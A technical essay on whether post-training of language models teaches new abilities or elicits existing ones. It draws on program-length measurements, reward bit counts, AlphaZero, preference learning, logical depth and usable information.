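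So Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure length directly. A task $T$ consists of a source of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{the score of }P\text{ on }T\text{ is at least }\delta\},$$

where the program $P$ can use the weights without their counting towards its length. $C(T_\delta)$ is the same quantity for programs without the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many useful tasks, the shortest program is long without the pretrained model and short with it.

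Including the score $\delta$ in the definition resolves part of the old disagreement. Critics of the hypothesis pointed to gains from much more fine-tuning, but both sides can be right if the first 70% of accuracy takes a few hundred bytes and the last few points take megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose the length at which adaptation stops being superficial, so they measure the whole trade-off between length and score.

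To find short programs, they wrote Python scripts and measured the length of each one, including any data it contained but not Python's libraries. Some scripts contained a prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained a training set, which the model compresses one batch at a time as it learns. The length of such a script is essentially the MDL from the calculation of EDL. The remaining scripts contained a trained adapter, at 16 bits per parameter or fewer. Only the finished program counts, so an adapter's length doesn't include the 395,000 mathematics examples used to train it.

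### A few kilobytes

Without help, the pretrained models SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion) got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest model to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as using no commas, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes.

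Most of the 4,358 bits encode Python scripts, not mathematics. The scripts take 3,704 bits in the programs that contain prompts and 2,832 bits in those that contain training examples, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits for the prompts or examples themselves. This small remainder is consistent with the base model knowing how to solve these problems but lacking a cue to do so.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, small training sets at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same curves to test other researchers' arguments. Chen and colleagues had found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for mathematical reasoning, and concluded that learning to reason is not superficial. On the curve, that method's programs were neither short nor accurate, so its failure is little evidence about what a short program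 can do. Liu and colleagues had compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight is 3 billion bits, while the whole mathematics training set takes 30 million, so a weight delta can be a hundred times longer than the data that produced it.

### What post-training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurement on models before and after post-training. The best score any program got from a randomly initialised Olmo 3 model with seven billion weights was 1.1% on GSM8K. Pretraining raised the best score to 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes), and reaching the best score on IFEval took about 3 megabytes. Before post-training, SmolLM3's accuracy on GSM8K kept rising up to a program length of about 6.2 gigabytes. After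 post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect, and the best scores were higher. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. They conclude that post-training brings strong performance within reach of programs shorter than a kilobyte.

The drop from gigabytes is mostly an artefact of storing every weight. The 6.2-gigabyte file is the full set of SmolLM3's fine-tuned weights at 16 bits each. The same fine-tuning run used the mathematics training set, which takes 30 million bits. By the replay argument, a program of less than 4 megabytes, containing that set and the training script, can rebuild the weights apart from rounding differences. Megabytes are therefore a fairer starting point, and the drop from there to about a kilobyte is still several hundredfold or more.

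The post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the weights already held the information that a program would otherwise have had to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the drop, and for that reason also measured translation and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their pretrained models generally come from the end of the first training stage. If that holds here, the drop also includes the effect of mid-training, for which SmolLM3's developers used another 3.2 trillion tokens.

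They describe the drop as showing what it means for post-training to resurface what a model learned in pretraining. Their own definitions support a different description. They define the information that a model contains about a task as $I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, the amount by which the model shortens the program. Nobody can measure $C(T_\delta)$ in practice, since that would mean finding the shortest program that solves the task with no model at all. But it cancels when one compares two models:

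$$I(T_\delta;\theta_{\text{post}})-I(T_\delta;\theta_{\text{pre}})=C(T_\delta\mid\theta_{\text{pre}})-C(T_\delta\mid\theta_{\text{post}}).$$

Any drop in complexity is therefore an equal increase in the information the model contains about the task. For the Olmo model at 67.6% on GSM8K, the first term on the right is at most 5 million bits and the second cannot be negative, so everything after pretraining added at most 5 million bits. The measurement doesn't settle whether to call this surfacing or teaching, since most of the learning happened during pretraining on trillions of tokens, but 5 million bits is still a lot to learn about school mathematics.

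The 5 million is only an upper limit, and the true figure may be far smaller, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried only a few kinds of program. Theirs mostly gave the model a prompt, examples or an adapter and then let it answer. A program could also have the model answer each question a hundred times and return the most common answer, which takes a line or two of Python. If the base model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts and spreads its errors over many different answers, voting will nearly always find the right one. Fine-tuning the same model on worked solutions in an unfamiliar style might still produce a large EDL. Program length would then suggest elicitation, while EDL would suggest teaching, for the same model and the same problems.

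Program length also doesn't measure how long the program runs or how much of the work the model does. A few characters of Python can multiply five-digit numbers without using the model, so this task has low complexity given any model, including one with random weights. That doesn't mean a random network can multiply. The hypothesis excludes such cases by requiring that the task be complex without the model, but nobody can measure that half of the claim. The randomly initialised models are a partial check, since none of the programs performed well with them on GSM8K. But those programs were designed to get answers out of a language model, so their failure doesn't show that every program that solves GSM8K without one must be long.

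The argument that R1-Zero's rewards could only have selected abilities its base model already had also lacks a figure for task complexity. It requires a lower bound, and every estimate by Vergara-Browne and colleagues is an upper bound. Bit counts of this kind can show that a small amount of information is enough for a gain, but not that a large amount was necessary.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also suggest counting bits to judge whether to release a model's weights. An upper bound on program length is more helpful for this. If someone finds a one-kilobyte program that makes a model good at a dangerous task, anyone with the weights can copy the program and gain that ability, whether the training elicited it or taught it. If nobody finds one, such a program may still exist.

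## Does a low information content mean that nothing new was learned?

The usual argument for elicitation is that reinforcement learning puts few bits into a model and a new ability takes many, so the ability was already in the base model. The claim about reinforcement learning is sound if the model reads nothing from outside, because each pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit on average. The claim that a new ability takes many bits is weaker, because nobody has a lower limit for any real ability.

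### The best case for elicitation

DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that text could supply about 44 trillion bits, some 8 million times as many as the rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives an explanation of the result that fits the elicitation reading. According to its appendix, the pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such data can write plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones and make them more likely. But the introduction also suggests that training without human examples may bring out "novel reasoning capabilities". DeepSeek tested neither explanation.

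The base model was necessary. A language model with random weights would practically never pass, so its scores would all be zero and it would learn nothing from them. Pretraining therefore supplied nearly all the information in the finished model. But the base model may still have lacked the ability, much as a pianist who can read music and play scales has most of what a sonata requires but still has to practise it.

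The most plausible argument for elicitation, the view that the last step of training produced nothing new, comes from counting. Suppose only one in 2ᴹ of all possible settings of a model's weights can solve olympiad problems. A message of *N* bits can specify one of at most 2ᴺ settings. If *M* is much larger than *N*, it seems the message could specify a good setting only if the base model had already narrowed down the choice.

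This would be right if the training program matched messages to settings at random. But the program computes the settings, so they may be nothing like a random sample. Even if the message is empty, the program produces one particular network, which can be very good.

### Chess from the rules alone

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe such a program. AlphaZero's network starts with random weights. Given a chess position, it produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by these outputs, and records in **π** how often it tried each move. The rules then score the finished game as *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the loss

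$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term improves the network's prediction of the result, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from a better guess.

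The program learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so the network must have become very good at judging which moves were worth examining. During training it also began to play each of the twelve openings that people play most, without learning from human games.

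Ben could replay the run from the rules, the training program and the seed, with no scores from Ana, because the rules determine every result. Counting each result as new information would give up to 1.58 bits per game (log₂ 3), or about 70 million bits in total. Silver and colleagues list three things they gave the program about chess beyond the rules: a way to encode the board and the moves, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of a game. Training took the network from random play to beating the champion, and it required no outside information about how to play well.

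The skill was already in the rules in the sense that it follows from them logically, just as every theorem follows from its axioms. But this sense of "already there" doesn't help us decide whether training taught anything, because by that standard anyone who has just learned the rules of chess already has a grandmaster's skill.

A better reply is that AlphaZero had advantages that language models lack. Its search supplied a corrected set of move probabilities at every turn, whereas a policy gradient gets one score for a long attempt. So the chess result refutes the general claim that a new ability needs many bits from outside, but it doesn't show that R1-Zero gained its ability in the same way. Also, although AlphaZero's method is general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

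Training can fail to find a skill even when the skill has a short description. In the parity puzzle, a model has to multiply a row of +1s and −1s, and the rule fits in one line. Tsilivis and colleagues note that even a shallow language model could represent the direct calculation for any number of inputs, yet their larger models failed to learn it from millions of examples. AlphaZero-style programs also do badly at the game of Nim on large boards, although its perfect strategy is a simple parity calculation.

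### Nine hundred comparisons

The rules of chess determine who has won, but some goals exist only in a person's head, so the information about them has to come from outside. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and either chose the clip that looked more like a backflip or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare.

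A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a score $\hat r$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1}+e^{\sum \hat r_2}},$$

where the sums run over each clip. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trained the robot's controller to get high scores from the reward model. The program showed the person the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most.

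The simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again after about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) counts these as 900 bits. They could contain at most 1,800 bits, because each comparison had four possible answers. The controller began by acting at random and accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, but the comparisons were its only guidance about what to do. Christiano and colleagues even changed the environments so that an episode would not end when a robot fell over, because the ending would have given the learner a hint.

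The comparisons specified the goal. They contained very little information about how hard to push each joint at each moment, which the controller learned by trial and error in the simulator. OpenAI also got a backflip, though a less elegant one, from a hand-written reward function of a little over 200 characters, or less than 2,000 bits. The two descriptions of the goal are therefore similar in size. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports teaching Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons. The harder movement took fewer bits, but the numbers are only roughly comparable because the two projects used different reward models.

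The number of bits alone did not determine the result. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent performed poorly, because the reward model had only seen clips of an agent that still played badly. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

The 900-bit figure for the backflip depends on having the simulator. Ben has a copy, so he needs only the comparisons, but a robot in a real workshop would also have to get information about its floor and joints from outside, through observations. A critic could say that the simulator did the teaching, and that is a fair objection to calling the backflip a 900-bit skill in every setting. It doesn't support the view that training only elicited an existing skill, because the controller started with random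 weights and had no backflip to elicit. R1-Zero's rewards could supply nearly 6,000 times as many bits as these comparisons, and its base model knew a great deal before training began.

### Work without information

In mathematics, the difference between information and work is even clearer. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state, and finding a proof took more than 350 years. Yet a short program can print a proof by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length, running a proof checker on each, and stopping at the first one that proves the theorem. The axioms, the checker and the statement fit in a few pages, so the program's proof has a short description, however long the proof is.

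The program is useless because it would never finish. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000 alone. Factoring a very large product of two primes poses a similar problem. The product determines its prime factors, so someone who reveals them adds no information, but nobody may be able to find them without that help.

Now suppose Ben has unlimited computing power. The correct answers to DeepSeek's mathematics problems follow from the axioms, so he can work out the answer key. The limit on the information about mathematics that he can get from the rewards falls from millions of bits to zero. If few bits showed that a model had learned nothing new, zero bits would show it conclusively. By the same argument, no mathematician could have learned to solve a new kind of problem. The argument fails because it measures learning by a quantity that ignores how much computation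 is needed.

Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, proposed a measure that includes it. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls it logical depth, and it is roughly the time needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest one. Imagine feeding a computer random programs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it prints $x$ and stops, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is $t$-deep, with $b$ bits of confidence, if

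$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)}<2^{-b}.$$

For $b=10$, this means that less than a thousandth of the probability of printing $x$ comes from programs that finish within $t$ steps.

A million zeros are shallow because a one-line program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because the shortest program contains them and copies them out. The second million digits of π may be deep because the known short programs take a long time to reach them, but nobody has proved this. Bennett also states a "slow growth law" that no fast process can make a deep object from a shallow one.

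An untrained AlphaZero network is shallow, because a seed and a few lines of code generate its weights immediately. The trained network also has a short description, but the known way of producing it from that description takes 45,000 hours of chip time, or about five years on a single chip. The two networks may therefore have nearly the same description length but very different depths. The difference in depth is also unproved, since somebody might find a much faster way to train a chess program.

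Reinforcement learning on a language model also uses a lot of computation. In a comparison for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that a model processes more than 10,000 tokens for each bit of reward, and he treats this as a sign of inefficiency. Some of that processing is surely wasted, but some may be how the model improves.

Computation also matters when the trained model answers a question. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's attempts from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and reports that accuracy and average length then jumped. This change takes very few bits to describe, but it let the model work longer on each problem.

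However, depth does not measure ability. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) proposes that an object is valuable only if all of its short programs run slowly. This may be necessary for some kinds of value, but it can't be sufficient, because the second million digits of π would then be highly valuable.

### Information that a learner can use

Logical depth applies to single objects, and a related idea applies to predictions. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts with the example of an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages share a great deal of information with the opponent's plans, in the usual sense of information theory, but an army that can't break the code learns nothing from them.

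The paper therefore defines information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can actually use:

$$\text{usable information}=L_0-L_X.$$

Here $L_0$ is the lowest average loss any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$, and $L_X$ is the lowest average loss when the predictor sees $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition gives ordinary mutual information.

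Suppose the products in a multiplication test are spread evenly over 1,024 values. Without seeing the question, a model needs 10 bits to encode an answer. If it gives the right product a probability of 1/16 after reading the question, it still needs 4 bits, so the question supplies 6 usable bits. If training then raises that probability to 1/2, the model needs only 1 bit, and the question supplies 9 usable bits. The ordinary mutual information between question and answer is 10 bits both before and after training, because the question determines the answer.

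The replay argument relies on the data processing inequality, which holds for ordinary information but not for usable information. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), decrypting a text increases its usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. So a model can gain usable information by computing on what it already has, and a limit on the bits in its rewards does not limit this gain.

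This also makes the elicitation reading more precise. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about something but little that another model can use. A base model's weights may well hold the information needed for olympiad problems in a form that the model cannot use until reinforcement learning makes it usable. Whether to call this elicitation depends on how much computation the conversion takes. If a single sentence in the prompt is enough, most people would say that the model could already solve the problems. If it takes millions of attempts, the model is more like the army with the intercepted messages, which nobody would describe as knowing its opponent's plans.

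### Codes and calculations

The original argument is right for some abilities. Suppose a model must learn a million random 20-bit codes, one for each of a million account numbers. The codes hold 20 million bits, and R1-Zero's rewards could supply at most 5.3 million. Even with perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, that is enough for only about 266,000 codes. If the checker only marks complete guesses as right or wrong, each guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and the whole run would find about five codes. If the model knew all the codes at the end of such a run, they must have come from the base model or from outside text, such as the prompts.

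A list of a million products of five-digit numbers would take about 33 million bits, but a model doesn't need to receive it, because a short rule generates every entry.

Most useful abilities mix arbitrary facts with skills that a model can work out from what it already has. A doctor reasons from symptoms to causes but also has to know which drugs interact, and most of those interactions can't be deduced from first principles. This might help explain why, in Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved programming but did little for law, finance or medicine. However, their comparison was not designed to separate facts from reasoning.

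### Selecting again and again

Critics of reinforcement learning sometimes say that it selects rather than teaches. A policy gradient does work by selection, but this doesn't settle whether repeated selection is limited to what the base model could have produced.

A single round of selection can't, in practice, find answers that are extremely unlikely under the base model. Picking the best of a million attempts takes about 20 bits, and it can find an answer that the base model writes once in a million times. An answer with a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, which corresponds to 300 bits, would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

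Suppose, though, that this answer consists of 300 separate yes-or-no choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. A checker passes each attempt that has more correct choices than the typical attempt in its batch, but doesn't reveal which choices were correct. The developer trains the model on the attempts that passed, then repeats this with a new batch.

An average attempt starts with 150 correct choices, and the better half of the first batch averages about 157. After one round of training, the model therefore makes each choice correctly about 52.3% of the time, which raises the probability of a perfect answer from 2⁻³⁰⁰ to about 2⁻²⁸⁰. With 10,000 attempts per batch, most attempts will be perfect after roughly 40 rounds, or 400,000 attempts. The checker can supply up to 400,000 bits over those attempts, far more than the 300 needed, so the result is consistent with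 the limit on rewards.

Each round of post-training selects only from what the current model can write, but it also changes the model that the next round selects from. Natural selection is cumulative in the same way, and it produced eyes in the descendants of animals that had none.

The example depends on the checker telling a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. If only a perfect answer passed, no attempt in the first batch would succeed and selection could not begin. Real training often uses such all-or-nothing scores, but easier problems can provide the intermediate steps, as they did in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment. Cumulative selection is not guaranteed to get as far as it does in the example. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often narrowed the set of problems a model could solve when given many attempts, which is the opposite of what happens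 in the example.

### Three meanings of "already there"

People who say that an ability was already in the base model can mean at least three things:

- The base model gives the right behaviour some probability above zero.
- The base model shows the behaviour within a number of attempts that somebody can afford.
- A short program, with the base model available to it, produces the behaviour.

Yue and colleagues tested whether models could solve problems in a practical number of attempts, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of programs. The table, which sets the practical number at 1,000 attempts, shows that these tests can give different answers for the same case.

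| Ability | Some probability? | Likely within 1,000 attempts? | Short program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained AlphaZero network beats Stockfish | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model that uses the long parity method once in 4 answers solves the puzzle by that method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model that uses the long parity method once in a million answers solves the puzzle by that method | Yes | No | Yes |
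| A model recites a million random codes | Yes | No | No |

AlphaZero is the clearest case where the tests give different answers. A random network gives every legal move some probability, so it could in principle play a perfect game, but sampling one would take far too long. Yet the rules, the training program and a seed make up a short program that turns the network into one that can beat Stockfish. The untrained network therefore already had that ability if the test is program length, but was nowhere near it if the test is sampling time.

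Having some probability is too weak a test to be useful, because every language model passes it for every ability. The program test is stricter, but it sets no limit on running time, so any ability that a short program can compute counts as already there, including the ability to prove theorems nobody has proved yet. Donoway and colleagues' measure, EDL, is also in bits, but it depends on a particular training method, so it can give a different answer.

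Asking whether a model can succeed within a limited number of attempts is closest to what people usually mean by an ability, but the answer depends on the limit. In the parity puzzle, one model uses the long method in a quarter of its answers. Someone could sample ten of them and keep the longest, which would be right about 97% of the time without any training. For the model that uses the long method once in a million answers, allowing 10 million attempts would change the "No" in the table to "Yes".

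The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the budget may include training on the model's own successes, then everything that reinforcement learning achieves within that budget was "already there" by definition, and the elicitation claim can't be false. The claim is worth testing only if the budget is limited to sampling and prompting, so that it would be false if reinforcement learning went beyond what they can reach within that budget.

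### Many bits, little ability

A model can also absorb many bits and gain little. Bennett regards an object's information content as a measure of its randomness more than of its organisation. His example is the genome. Proteins that do apparently identical jobs in different species differ by several percent, so part of the genetic code records what he calls "frozen accidents", outcomes of evolution that could just as well have been different. Because of these accidents, two cells from opposite ends of an animal's body share at least roughly a hundred million bits that don't account for how the animal works.

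A trained model also contains accidental details of this kind, such as memorised coin tosses or the parts of a weight delta that differ between two runs on the same kind of task.

Supervised examples can supply many bits about style. To make R1-Zero's successor more readable, DeepSeek began its training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. If there were 3,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, they would hold about 15 million bits at 1 bit per token, nearly three times the most that R1-Zero's rewards could supply. The first intermediate model, R1-Dev1, scored 71.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. But it solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, and did worse on a test of short factual questions.

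The examples affected more than style, since 59.0% is still far above the base model's 15.6%. DeepSeek attributed the weaker reasoning to the small dataset, and more examples might have closed the gap. But even a small supervised fine-tuning dataset can contain more bits than all of R1-Zero's rewards, and R1-Zero was better at mathematics.
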